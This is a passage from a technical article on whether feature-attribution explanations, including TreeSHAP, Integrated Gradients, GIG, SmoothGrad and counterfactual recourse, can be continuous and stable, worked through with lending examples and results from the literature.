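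This works well for one border at a time. But three features close to their borders give eight neighbouring boxes, and ten give 1,024, which is too many explanations to read.

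## Decision trees and other models that jump

LIME's attributions jump because the method adds bins and segments to the model. A decision tree's output already jumps, so no attribution method for it can be both continuous and complete.

### Complete scores jump with the model

Take any scores φ that are complete for a fixed baseline. For two inputs x and x′, the output at the baseline cancels, which leaves

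f(x) − f(x′) = Σ [φᵢ(x) − φᵢ(x′)]

and therefore

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ Σ |φᵢ(x) − φᵢ(x′)|

If every score is continuous, the right side approaches zero as x′ approaches x, so the left side does too and the model is continuous. This is why Montavon and colleagues assume a continuous model. Complete scores for a tree must jump wherever its output does, and the sizes of their jumps must add up to at least the size of the jump in the output.

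Likewise, a sum of differentiable scores is differentiable, so where a ReLU network has a kink, at least one of a complete method's scores has a corner or a jump. The corner in the test function's Shapley values was therefore unavoidable.

The argument holds only if the baseline is fixed. If the baseline changed with the input, for example to the nearest training case in the same leaf of the tree, the model's output at the baseline could jump together with f(x), and the scores could all stay at zero. A marginal average counts as fixed because the average output is the same for every input.

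### A tree with two features

Suppose a lender scales an applicant's credit history (x1) and income (x2) from 0 to 1 and approves the application if both exceed 0.5. The output is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal.

With the baseline (0, 0), neither feature alone can produce an approval, so the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5) for every approved applicant and (0, 0) for everyone else. If income falls from 0.501 to 0.499 while credit history stays at 0.9, both scores drop by 0.5, for a total change of 1, the smallest that completeness allows. The score for credit history changes even though credit history does not, because a good history contributes nothing here without sufficient income.

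The gradient is zero wherever it exists, so Integrated Gradients returns (0, 0) for practically every applicant. These scores don't jump, but they give the applicant no information, and they aren't complete, since they add up to 0 for an approved applicant whose output is 1 above the baseline.

### TreeSHAP

Tree models are common in lending and medicine, and software usually explains them with TreeSHAP. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) presents TreeSHAP as a way to compute exact Shapley values without trying every set of features. To find f(S), the algorithm goes down the tree from the top. At a split on a feature in S, it follows the applicant's value. At any other split, it takes both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that followed it.

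Doing this separately for every set would take time proportional to T·L·2ᴹ, for T trees with up to L leaves each and M features. TreeSHAP instead records, in a single pass, the proportion of sets of each size that reach each leaf. This takes time proportional to T·L·D², where D is the depth of the deepest tree. Explaining one prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 100 features took 0.08 seconds.

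The calculation involves no random sampling, so its results don't vary from run to run. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) emphasise this as an advantage over methods that work with any model. Exact scores can still jump as the input changes, but sampling noise can't be the cause.

If credit history and income are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, a quarter of applicants are approved. TreeSHAP then compares each applicant with an average output of 0.25:

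| Credit history | Income | Output | TreeSHAP scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.5 | above 0.5 | 1 | (0.375, 0.375) |
| above 0.5 | below 0.5 | 0 | (0.125, −0.375) |
| below 0.5 | above 0.5 | 0 | (−0.375, 0.125) |
| below 0.5 | below 0.5 | 0 | (−0.125, −0.125) |

The scores jump between the last two rows, although the output stays at 0. If the tree splits on credit history first, those two rows even belong to the same leaf. Extending every threshold in a tree across the whole input space divides that space into a grid of boxes. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) proves that TreeSHAP scores, and Shapley values based on marginal averages, are constant inside each box. One leaf can cover several boxes, so the scores can jump within a leaf.

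Trees built by the CatBoost library are an exception. They use the same split at every node of a level, so their leaves coincide with the boxes. Shapley values based on conditional averages can vary inside a box, because their replacement values depend on the input.

### Two trees, one function

The version of TreeSHAP described above is called path-dependent, and its scores depend on how the tree is built. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* demonstrates this with two trees that compute the same function but split on their two features in opposite orders. In one region, which holds 27% of the data, the published numbers give these scores:

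| Method | Tree that splits on x2 first | Tree that splits on x1 first |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | (−0.49, −0.25) | (−0.29, −0.45) |
| Marginal Shapley values | (−0.40, −0.35) | (−0.40, −0.35) |

The larger attribution moves from one feature to the other even though no prediction changes. Path-dependent TreeSHAP therefore fails implementation invariance, and so it also fails continuity in the model. The two trees also score almost equally on the criteria training algorithms use to choose splits, so a small change in the training data could determine which tree a lender gets.

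A second version, interventional TreeSHAP, estimates marginal Shapley values from a background dataset, typically of 100 to 1,000 cases. It gives both trees the same scores if the background data is the same.

Even so, continuity in the model guarantees little for trees. Lin and colleagues bound the change in scores by the largest difference between two models' outputs. Moving the income threshold from 0.5 to 0.5001 changes the output by 1 for some applicants, which is the largest difference two such models can have, even though the two trees are nearly identical.

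### Adding more trees

Most tree models combine hundreds of trees. Their Shapley values are the sum of the values for the individual trees, so they are also piecewise constant, on a grid that includes every tree's thresholds. A model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features could have about a million splits, or 10,000 per feature. The grid's boxes are then so small that an ordinary measurement error crosses many borders.

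How much the scores jump at each border depends on how the model combines its trees. A random forest averages its trees, so in a forest of 100 trees with outputs between 0 and 1, a threshold that belongs to a single tree can move the prediction by at most 0.01. But many trees may share a threshold, particularly if the outcome in the data really changes abruptly there, and their jumps then add up. Boosting sums its trees instead of averaging them, with each new tree correcting the errors of earlier ones, so adding trees doesn't necessarily make the jumps smaller.

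Bühlmann and Yu (2002), in *Analyzing Bagging*, showed that averaging over models trained on resampled data smooths hard decisions, because resampling moves the thresholds. The effect is easiest to calculate for Mondrian forests, whose trees choose their splits at random without looking at the data. Mourtada, Gaïffas and Scornet (2018), in *Minimax optimal rates for Mondrian trees and forests*, describe the random process in enough detail to work out how often a split separates two inputs. The probability is

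1 − exp(−λ · ‖x − x′‖₁)

where λ sets how finely the trees divide the space. Inputs that share a leaf get the same prediction from that tree. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, the average over infinitely many trees therefore changes by at most λ times the distance between the inputs. With λ = 10, moving one feature by 0.001 changes the prediction by at most 0.01.

So the limit is a continuous model with a finite Lipschitz constant, and its Shapley values for a fixed baseline are also continuous. Any finite forest still has jumps, but they shrink as the number of trees grows.

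Trees can also introduce jumps into explanations of continuous models. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) notes that people train tree ensembles to imitate other models and then explain the ensembles with TreeSHAP. If the original model is a neural network with continuous outputs, the jumps in the explanation come entirely from the tree ensemble.

### Crediting the jumps along a path

In *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (2019), Merrill, Ward and colleagues extend Integrated Gradients to models that jump. They worked at a lending company, where a typical system might combine trees with a neural network and then convert the result to a rank among all applicants. Integrated Gradients misses the trees' contribution to such a system.

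Merrill and colleagues' method, GIG, follows the same straight line from the baseline to the input. GIG integrates the gradient as usual where the model is smooth. Where the line crosses a threshold on a single feature, GIG assigns the whole jump in output to that feature. Where the line crosses several thresholds at the same point, GIG divides the jump among their features by the Shapley formula, using the model's outputs in the regions that meet there. The scores are complete, and Merrill and colleagues prove that no other method satisfies their axioms, none of which requires continuity in the input.

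In the lender's tree, on the straight line from the baseline (0, 0) to an applicant at (0.91, 0.90), credit history passes 0.5 after 54.9% of the line. Income is still too low at that point, so the output stays at 0. Income passes 0.5 after 55.6%, and the output jumps to 1. The whole change is attributed to income, so the scores are (0, 1). For an applicant at (0.90, 0.91), credit history crosses last and the scores are (1, 0).

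The output is 1 at both inputs and everywhere between them, so completeness doesn't force this jump. As with the jump in Integrated Gradients on the test function, the cause is a small change in the input that moves the whole line to the other side of a corner. Merrill and colleagues report that only a few crossings in a thousand involved more than one threshold. This keeps the calculation fast, but the scores can still jump between two inputs whose lines pass on opposite sides of a corner, even if neither line hits it.

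In practice, users average GIG over many baselines. If the baselines are spread evenly over the square where both features are below 0.5, the scores become (0.49, 0.51) at the first input and (0.51, 0.49) at the second. With a finite number of baselines, each one adds its own small jump to the scores.

GIG scores also depend on how the lender records the features. If income is stored as its square, it passes its threshold earlier on the line, and the scores at (0.91, 0.90) change from (0, 1) to (1, 0). Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020) acknowledge in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* that such transformations change the scores from straight-line methods but not Shapley values. They still prefer the straight line because it usually stays closer to real data. Shapley values also use combinations such as a perfect credit history with no income,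 where the model may have had little training data. In their experiments with missing data, this could make Shapley values less consistent than GIG.

They also prove that the choice of path does not affect the scores when a model is a sum of functions of one feature each. This includes any ensemble whose trees each have only one split. The score for income then depends on income alone, and it jumps exactly where the model's function of income jumps.

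### Soft splits

A soft tree replaces each yes-or-no split with a gradual one. The lender's tree becomes

f(x1, x2) = s(x1) · s(x2), where s(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−(z − 0.5)/w))

and w sets the width of the transition. The model is now differentiable, so Integrated Gradients works and all the methods in this section that failed to be continuous have a smooth function to explain. With w = 0.01, lowering income from 0.501 to 0.499 at a credit history of 0.9 changes the Shapley values by 0.05 in total, compared with 1 for the original tree.

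Narrow transitions bring back most of the problem. At (0.91, 0.90), Integrated Gradients gives (0.41, 0.59) with w = 0.01 and (0.02, 0.98) with w = 0.001, approaching GIG's (0, 1). Another drawback of the soft tree is that an applicant no longer follows a single path to a single leaf, so a short list of conditions can't explain the decision. And if the lender still approves or refuses people at a cutoff, the decision jumps there even though the tree's output doesn't.

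### Labels, rounding and routing

The completeness result applies to any model whose output jumps. The work on TreeSHAP and GIG covers trees in detail. For class labels, rounded networks and hard routing, the conclusions here come from the inequality and from worked examples.

**Class labels.** A network's probabilities may be continuous while the label it assigns is not, so attributions for the label can jump where attributions for the probabilities do not. For the lender who approves couples whose larger income is above 1.005, the Shapley values for the score barely change between P and Q. Those for the approval go from (1, 0) to (0, 1), because only the first income is above the cutoff at P and only the second is at Q.

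**Quantised networks.** Quantisation stores a network's numbers with fewer digits to save memory and time. Rounding only the weights leaves a ReLU network continuous, since the result is another ReLU network, but rounding the neurons' outputs makes it jump. With 8 bits, a value between 0 and 1 can take 256 levels, about 0.004 apart; with 2 bits, it can take four, a third apart. The gradient through a rounded value is zero almost everywhere, as it is in a decision tree.

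Mild rounding changes Shapley values only slightly. If rounding changes no output of a two-feature model by more than 0.01, the scores stay within 0.03 of the unrounded network's scores, according to the model-change bound from Lin and colleagues. Any jumps are therefore at most about 0.06. Strictly speaking, all software rounds its numbers, so continuity is a property of the function a program approximates.

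**Hard routing.** Some large networks contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each input. The output can jump when this selection changes. Suppose the router selects the two highest-ranked experts and weights their outputs by 0.6 and 0.4. If the second and third experts are tied, a tiny change in the input can replace one with the other, and the layer's output jumps by 0.4 times the difference between their outputs.

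The output does not jump if the two experts agree at the border. For example, the test function can be written as a model that sends the input to an expert that returns x1 if x1 is larger, and otherwise to one that returns x2. If the second expert returned 0.9 · x2 instead, the output would fall by about 0.1 at the diagonal near (1, 1), and complete scores would have to change by at least that much.

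### Text

A text is a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and no token lies halfway between "good" and "bad". If distance means the number of tokens replaced, the smallest possible change is 1. Every attribution map is then continuous, because a change smaller than 1 leaves the text the same. This holds even if replacing one token changes the scores by a large amount.

The Lipschitz constant is more useful here because it gives the largest change in scores per replaced token. The completeness inequality still holds. If replacing "very" with "not" lowers a review's output from 0.9 to 0.1, scores that satisfy completeness must change by at least 0.8 in total.

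A language model converts each token to a vector, and continuity of an attribution map has its usual meaning for these vectors. Integrated Gradients, for instance, moves from all-zero vectors to the vectors of the actual text and adds up the scores of each token's coordinates. If the map from vectors to token scores has a Lipschitz constant of 5 and the vectors for "film" and "movie" are 0.1 apart, swapping the words changes the scores by at most 0.5.

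This guarantee is useful only to the extent that words with similar vectors have similar meanings, and words with opposite meanings can have similar vectors because they occur in similar sentences. Most points between the vectors also correspond to no text, so smooth behaviour there may never matter to a reader. A spelling mistake can split one token into three, so that the explanations for the correct and misspelled text have different numbers of scores, as they do when an image's superpixels change.

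### Whether the jumps are faults

An applicant with a credit history of 0.9 and an income of 0.501 gets a loan, while one with the same credit history and an income of 0.499 does not. United States law requires lenders to tell refused applicants the main factors behind the decision. An explanation that changed gradually between these two incomes would misdescribe the lender's rule, just as it would misdescribe a rule about whether an applicant is 25. Because the jump is in the rule itself, anyone who objects to it should object to the rule rather than the explanation.

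This defence covers only the part of the jump that the output requires. The total change in the scores shows how much each method adds:

| Change in the applicant | Change in output | Shapley, zero baseline | TreeSHAP | GIG, zero baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.501) to (0.9, 0.499) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.1, 0.501) to (0.1, 0.499) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0.91, 0.90) to (0.90, 0.91) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

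TreeSHAP's extra jump is defensible because it reflects a difference between the two applicants in the second row. Both are refused, but better credit history alone would get the first one approved, while the second would also need more income. TreeSHAP attributes the first refusal to credit history alone and the second to both features equally.

GIG's extra jump is harder to justify, because both applicants in the third row clear both thresholds comfortably. Merrill and colleagues count sharp separation as a strength in one experiment. They trained trees to tell apart points from two overlapping ovals, and GIG's scores formed three groups, one for each oval and one for the overlap, more clearly than TreeSHAP's. But those groups match differences in the model's output, and the model gives the two approved applicants the same output.

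Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 people to divide credit in such a case. In the tree the participants saw, fever and cough together raised a patient's risk from 20 to 80, and the most common answer was to split the 60 points equally. GIG also splits them equally if both symptoms go from absent to present, because they cross their thresholds together, but it no longer does so if one feature crosses even slightly earlier.

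Measurement error makes the forced jumps more troubling, but not wrong. If recorded income has an error with a standard deviation of 0.01, an applicant whose true income is 0.501 is recorded below the 0.5 threshold 46% of the time. A stable explanation would hide how close the decision was to chance. The lender could report the scores together with the distance to the threshold, which changes continuously. For example, the lender could say that the recorded income was 0.001 below the threshold and that the records are accurate only to about 0.01.

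## Smoothing as a repair, and what it costs

Most repairs for discontinuous attributions replace the original model with a smoother one, either during training or only while computing the explanation. A soft split, for example, changes a decision tree to make it continuous. If the smoother model is used only for the explanation, the scores describe a model that nobody uses to make decisions.

### Averaging the gradient over noisy inputs

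SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input:

SG(x) = average of ∇f(x + noise)

The noise in each feature is independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) proposed the method in *SmoothGrad* because gradient heatmaps look grainy, and they suspected the cause was slopes that fluctuate over tiny distances. They moved in small steps from a photograph to a copy that a person couldn't tell apart from it. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the slopes for a single pixel changed a lot.

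The test function's slope in x1 is 1 where x1 is larger than x2 and 0 elsewhere. SmoothGrad's score for x1 is therefore the probability that x1 is larger than x2 after noise is added. This probability is Φ((x1 − x2)/(s√2)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| Noise width s | Scores at P | Ratio between P and Q | Scores at (1.10, 1.00) | Average output around P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
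| 0 (plain gradient) | (1, 0) | 141 | (1, 0) | 1.01 |
| 0.01 | (0.76, 0.24) | 74 | (1.00, 0.00) | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | (0.53, 0.47) | 8.0 | (0.76, 0.24) | 1.06 |
| 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.8 | (0.53, 0.47) | 1.57 |

At s = 0.1 the scores at Q are (0.47, 0.53), so the jump has become a gentle slope. At s = 1 almost every couple gets an even split, and the map is close to the constant map, which passes every continuity test.

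### The gradient of a blurred model

The last column of the table matters because SmoothGrad is the exact gradient of that average output. Wang and colleagues proved that averaging the gradients of f gives the same result as taking the gradient of

fₛ(x) = average of f(x + noise)

Gaussian smoothing blurs the model as a function of its inputs, not the picture itself. If q is the Gaussian density of the noise, then fₛ(x) is the integral of f(y)·q(y − x) over all y. Because x appears only inside q, which has derivatives of every order, fₛ has them too, whether f is a ReLU network or a decision tree.

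The scores also have a finite Lipschitz constant. If f has Lipschitz constant K, its gradients have length at most K. Moving the input moves the bell curve, and the average gradient can change only where the old and new curves don't overlap. The non-overlapping part is at most proportional to the distance moved divided by s, so the scores' Lipschitz constant is at most of order K/s, regardless of the number of features.

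In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues give the constant as K/(2s), which is slightly too small. For the test function with s = 0.1, K/(2s) is 5, but near the diagonal the scores change 5.6 times as fast as the input. One step of the proof drops a factor of 2, and restoring it gives K/s, or 10 for this function.

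Wang and colleagues give a second bound, 2F/s², for models whose output never exceeds F in absolute value. It doesn't involve K, so it stays finite however steep the model is.

### What the software returns

All of this holds for the exact average, which software can only estimate by sampling noisy copies. Smilkov and colleagues found that their heatmaps changed little beyond 50 copies.

If the software uses the same 50 noise samples for every input, the average is still piecewise constant in a ReLU network. Like the numerical version of Integrated Gradients, it jumps whenever one of the points it averages over crosses a kink. On the test function, this replaces one large jump with many small jumps of 0.02 each, and about three of the 50 points cross the diagonal between P and Q.

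With fresh noise for every input, the score at P has a standard deviation of 0.07 across runs, which is larger than the true difference between the scores at P and Q, 0.056. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.01 takes about 2,500 copies.

### Smoothing without derivatives

Averaging gradients achieves nothing for a decision tree, whose gradient is zero wherever it exists. But the blurred tree does have a useful gradient, and one can compute it from outputs alone:

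score of i = average of f(x + noise) · noiseᵢ / s²

The score is positive if the output tends to be higher when the noise raises feature i. For the lender's tree with s = 0.1, two applicants with a credit history of 0.9 and incomes of 0.501 and 0.499 both get scores of about (0.00, 3.99). The output drops from 1 to 0 between them, but completeness doesn't force the scores to jump, because they are slopes and don't have to add up to the output.

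The same formula describes C-LIME, the variant of LIME for continuous features. C-LIME draws its samples from a normal distribution around the input, weights them equally and fits a linear model, without bins or a penalty on large coefficients. Agarwal and colleagues proved that its coefficients and SmoothGrad's scores both approach

covariance of each feature with the output / s²

as the number of samples grows. They state this for any function. For a tree, though, only the C-LIME half is true, since SmoothGrad returns zero.

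The two methods also differ when the number of samples is finite. If both reuse the same noise for every input, C-LIME's scores on a ReLU network are continuous, like those of LIME without bins, but SmoothGrad's scores jump.

In tests on one simulated and two real datasets, SmoothGrad and C-LIME gave nearly the same scores after about 100 samples. Agarwal and colleagues also compared each input's scores with those of ten neighbours. SmoothGrad's scores settled after about 200 samples and varied less than C-LIME's. However, their networks used ELU, an activation function whose slope is continuous, so the plain gradient already had no jumps and the experiment mostly measures sampling noise.

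### Replacing ReLU with softplus

Softplus also smooths the gradient, but needs only one gradient computation. With β = 11.3, the softplus version of the test function, x2 + softplus(x1 − x2), has a gradient of (0.53, 0.47) at P and (0.76, 0.24) at (1.10, 1.00), the same as SmoothGrad with s = 0.1. Dombrowski and colleagues noticed this match for networks with one hidden layer.

The match depends on how the network computes its function, because softplus smooths each neuron over a fixed range of that neuron's input. The network x2 + 10·ReLU((x1 − x2)/10) also computes the test function. With the same β, its softplus version gives (0.503, 0.497) at P and only (0.53, 0.47) at (1.10, 1.00), as if the blur were ten times as wide. Softplus replacement therefore fails implementation invariance, whereas SmoothGrad satisfies it because the blurred model depends only on the function.

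### Training a flatter model

If a developer trains the network with softplus from the start, the explanation and the decisions come from the same model. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, compared this with smoothing after training. They measured each heatmap's graininess by its average spatial frequency, and how far each method shifted that average from the plain gradient's. They call this shift a proxy for the "explanation gap", the squared difference between the gradients of the real model and the smoothed one.

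| Image network | Graininess of the plain gradient | Graininess with SmoothGrad | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with ReLU | 0.390 | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| Trained with softplus, β = 0.9 | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.005 |

The plain gradient of the softplus network was less grainy than the smoothed gradient of the ReLU network, and by definition it has no gap. This is good evidence for changing the model instead of the explanation, but low graininess, like the smoothness that Erion and colleagues trained for, is not the same as continuity. The proxy also doesn't change if a heatmap's content moves to another part of the image, so a small value doesn't prove that two explanations agree.

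Other approaches keep ReLU and penalise steepness or curvature. Weight decay shrinks the slopes and the jumps between them, but it can't remove a kink. Halving the test function's output also halves the jump in its gradient, so the jump stays the same size relative to the output.

Wang and colleagues penalise the largest curvature of the training loss, which they compute from the approximate second derivatives

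W · (diag(p) − p·pᵀ) · Wᵀ

where W holds the slopes of the class outputs and p the class probabilities. The formula uses only the slopes in the current linear region, so it can't detect a kink next to the input. It works by making the slopes themselves smaller. It also nearly vanishes when the network is confident. With two classes, the middle factor has entries of 0.25 at even odds but about 0.01 at 99 to 1.

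They attacked the heatmaps of 500 CIFAR-10 images on networks trained in several ways. On nearly every measure, the attacks changed the heatmaps of networks trained with this penalty much less than those of ordinary networks, and about as little as those of networks trained on adversarially altered images. A penalty aimed directly at Integrated Gradients protected the heatmaps best, but it made networks much less accurate and much slower to train. Smilkov and colleagues found that training on noisy images also made heatmaps less grainy, and that adding SmoothGrad improved them further.

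### Measuring stability

Tests of these repairs need a number for stability. Max-sensitivity, from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* by Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, is the largest change in the scores within a distance r of the input:

max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

The result can depend heavily on r. At P with r = 0.02, the plain gradient scores 1.41 and SmoothGrad with s = 0.1 scores 0.11. With r = 0.005, the ball no longer reaches the diagonal, so the plain gradient scores a perfect 0, while SmoothGrad scores 0.03. On this measure, a discontinuous map can score better than an infinitely differentiable one at most inputs.

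Yeh and colleagues estimate the maximum from random samples, which Wang and colleagues consider a poor substitute for an attacker's deliberate search.

Relative Input Stability, the measure that *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* adapts, is in its usual form the largest value of

‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / ‖(x − x′) / x‖

where the inner divisions are feature by feature. Between P and Q it is about 11 for SmoothGrad with s = 0.1. For the plain gradient it is undefined, because the second score at P is zero. Software usually adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, and the result then depends mostly on that constant. The measure is therefore unkind to any method that gives irrelevant features exactly zero.

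### Does smoothing make the scores less faithful?

The answer depends on the size of the changes that the scores should predict. Yeh and colleagues measure infidelity by using the scores to predict the effect of random changes I:

infidelity = average of (Σ φᵢ·Iᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

If I is Gaussian with width s and the model is continuous, the scores with the lowest infidelity are the ordinary least squares solution, which is exactly SmoothGrad's scores for the same s. At P, for changes of width 0.1, the plain gradient has an infidelity of 0.0089 and SmoothGrad has 0.0045. For changes of width 0.001, the plain gradient predicts the change in output almost perfectly, while the squared error of SmoothGrad's scores for s = 0.1 is about 45% of the squared change in output.

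Infidelity should therefore fall as the smoothing approaches the width of the test changes and rise beyond it. Yeh and colleagues found this pattern on handwritten digits when they increased the smoothing radius from 0.1 to 2.0. Sensitivity fell throughout, while infidelity first fell and then gradually rose, so moderate smoothing improved both. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) cites this work as proof that stability and faithfulness need not conflict, although they can.

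If faithfulness is instead defined as closeness to the gradient at the input itself, smoothing can only reduce it, because the plain gradient is then perfect by definition. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) points out that many faithfulness measures reduce to how closely the scores match the gradient. Tan and Tian's 2023 measure is one of them, if the test perturbations are Gaussian and the comparison uses Euclidean distance.

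The result for MeTFA, a smoothing method based on statistical tests, also depends on the measure. In *Is your explanation stable?* (2022), MeTFA slightly lowered the faithfulness of some explanations on traditional measures but significantly raised it on new "robust" measures. The same researchers designed the method and the new measures, so the second result is weaker evidence than it looks. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* compared eight measures on attributions for uncertainty and concluded that no single one is sufficient.

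I would not read these results as a general trade-off between stability and faithfulness.

### Certificates from random masking

Some researchers want to prove stability rather than measure it. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) starts from an explanation that selects the most important parts of an image, for example the top quarter of 64 square patches. The explanation is stable with radius r if the model, shown only the selected patches, keeps its prediction when any r or fewer patches are added.

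To guarantee this, they blur the model with random masks instead of Gaussian noise. Each mask keeps a patch with probability λ and blacks it out otherwise, and the smoothed model averages the class probabilities over the masks. An added patch matters only in masks that keep it, so it changes each class probability by at most λ. The leading class can lose λ per patch while the runner-up gains λ, which gives

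certified radius = (top probability − second probability) / (2λ)

With probabilities of 0.80 and 0.10 and λ = 1/8, the radius is 2.8, so adding up to two patches cannot change the prediction. Even for a perfectly confident model, the radius is at most 1/(2λ), or four patches out of 64. Independent masks would require 2⁶⁴ evaluations for an exact average, but the proof also holds for dependent masks, and 64 carefully chosen ones are enough.

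A smaller λ gives a larger radius but a less accurate model, particularly for ResNet-50. Vision transformers tolerate missing patches better. The certificates are also conservative. When Xue and colleagues searched for additions that changed the prediction, the explanations often remained stable under additions covering up to half of the image.

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, give up certainty and keep the original model. They estimate the share of all possible additions of up to r patches that leave the prediction unchanged. To get within ε of the true share with probability 1 − δ, they need

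N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

random additions. For ε = δ = 0.1 that is 150, whatever the number of patches. If 141 of the 150 keep the prediction, the true share is at least 84%, with 90% confidence. This says little about an adversary, who needs only one bad addition. In one photograph, adding three patches to LIME's selection changed "loggerhead sea turtle" to "coral reef".

On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, each divided into 196 patches, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than Integrated Gradients and another gradient-based method, and all four had higher rates than a random selection. On tweets, the differences between methods were less clear. Mild masking, with λ of at least 0.5, often improved the rates with little loss of accuracy.

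Both guarantees hold the photograph and the explanation fixed and vary how much of the photograph the model is given, so neither concerns continuity. For the lender who approves couples whose larger income is above 1.005, winner takes all selects the first income at P and the second at Q. In both cases the selected income is enough for approval and adding the other changes nothing, so both explanations are perfectly stable in this sense, even though the map jumps between them. The guarantees cover any attribution method because they don't involve comparing its scores at two inputs.

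### When the blur matters

Sometimes the blurred model is the right one to explain. If incomes have a measurement error of 0.01, SmoothGrad with s = 0.01 averages over the incomes that the couple might really have. It gives the second partner a score of 0.24 at P, which is also the chance that the records have the two incomes in the wrong order.

The usual settings for images are much wider. Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, at least three times the largest change that Ghorbani and colleagues allowed in their attacks. The noise also makes some pixels darker than black or brighter than white, and the network was not trained on such values. *AdaptGrad* (2024) puts their share at up to 12.6% and says they cause some of the graininess that remains after smoothing.

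For a couple who earn $110,000 and $100,000, SmoothGrad with s = 0.1 gives the second partner a score of 0.24. A reader would expect a $1,000 raise for that partner to add $240 to the lender's figure, but any raise below $10,000 would add nothing. The score is correct as an average over similar couples but wrong for this couple.

The blurred tree hides even more, because it outputs about 0.50 for both the applicant with an income of 0.501 and the one with 0.499. The two therefore get the same scores, although the real tree approves one and refuses the other. Printing the blurred output next to the real one would reveal the problem, since the approved applicant would show 0.50 against 1 and the refused one 0.50 against 0.

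## Counterfactual explanations and the impossibility theorem for recourse

Smoothing can make scores continuous, but a person who receives the smoothed scores may learn nothing useful about how to change the decision. Fokkema and colleagues proved that for some models, no attribution map can be continuous and also always point people towards a change that would help them.

### The nearest change as an attribution

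A counterfactual explanation is an input that would have led to a different decision, such as the same loan application with a higher income. If x is a refused input and x′ is the nearest input that the model accepts, the difference x′ − x has one number per feature, so it is an attribution map. If income is measured in units of $100,000, a score of 0.09 for income corresponds to earning $9,000 more.

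Suppose the lender approves every couple whose larger income is at least 1.10. The smallest change that gets approval is (0.09, 0) at P and (0, 0.09) at Q. The ratio is about 13, and it grows without limit for closer pairs. If the lender instead requires both partners to earn at least 1.10, the smallest changes are (0.09, 0.10) and (0.10, 0.09), and the ratio is 1.41.

These scores are not complete, because they add up to the required change in the features rather than a change in the output. They can therefore be continuous even when the model is not. In the lender's tree, where both thresholds are 0.5, an applicant at (0.9, 0.499) gets the scores (0, 0.001), and one at (0.9, 0.501) gets (0, 0). The second score changes by only 0.001, although the decision is different for the two applicants.

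### The disc

Fokkema and colleagues give an example where the advice jumps although the model is continuous. The model f(x) = ‖x‖ − 1 refuses every input inside the circle of radius 1 and accepts the rest. The nearest way out is to move straight outwards, so the scores are x/‖x‖ − x:

| Input | Scores |
|---|---|
| (0.01, 0) | (0.99, 0) |
| (−0.01, 0) | (−0.99, 0) |
| (0, 0.01) | (0, 0.99) |

Every point on the circle is equally near the centre. If we choose (1, 0) as the advice at the centre, it contradicts the advice at (−0.01, 0), (−0.001, 0) and so on. Every other choice has the same problem, so no choice makes the map continuous.

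This shows only that the shortest change is discontinuous. A different rule might recommend longer changes that vary continuously with the input and still work. To rule that out, Fokkema and colleagues had to define when a recommendation works.

### Recourse sensitivity

Their definition has three parts:

- **Reach.** The person can change x to any y within a distance δ. Further constraints are possible, for example that age can only increase.
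- **Utility.** A function u(x, y) measures how much the person gains by changing x to y, and the person is satisfied if it is at least τ. For someone who wants approval, u could be f(y) and τ could be 0. For someone who wants a credit score 20 points higher, u is f(y) − f(x) and τ is 20.
- **Direction.** Let T(x) be the set of all inputs within reach that would satisfy the person. Wherever T(x) is not empty, the scores must point towards one of its members:

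φ(x) = α(y − x) for some α > 0 and some y in T(x)

A method that meets this condition is called recourse sensitive. The condition is weak, since the scores can have any length and point towards any change that works. If no change within reach works, the scores can be anything. But they can't all be zero for someone who is unsatisfied and has a change within reach that works.

The nearest counterfactual always satisfies recourse sensitivity, because if it is out of reach, so is every other counterfactual. Recourse sensitivity is therefore easy to achieve when continuity is not required.

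For the disc, whether a method can achieve both depends on the reach:

| Reach | Both possible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | yes | People near the centre can't get out, so their scores can be zero |
| From 1 to just under 2 | no | Everyone can get out, but not in every direction |
| 2 or more | yes | Everyone can get out in any direction, so "move left" works for all |

In the middle case, someone near the edge can't leave the disc by crossing the whole of it, so their scores can't point straight at the centre. The Poincaré–Bohl lemma from topology then implies that any continuous map gives scores of zero somewhere inside the disc. But everyone inside can leave, so scores of zero are not valid there.

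### The theorem and its proof

The theorem states that, for every reach above zero and every threshold τ, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and continuous.

The theorem's conditions are mild. The utility must depend only on the model's outputs before and after the change, and some change in output must turn an unsatisfied person into a satisfied one. The input space must also contain a straight line that is longer than the reach and along which people can move. The theorem holds whether people can change every feature, change only a few, or move only in certain directions.

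The function f(x) = x² shows the idea of the proof. Suppose a person with a reach of 1 wants to raise the output by 0.5:

1. If x is above 0.25, only a move to the right can succeed, so the score must be positive.
2. If x is below −0.25, only a move to the left can succeed, so the score must be negative.
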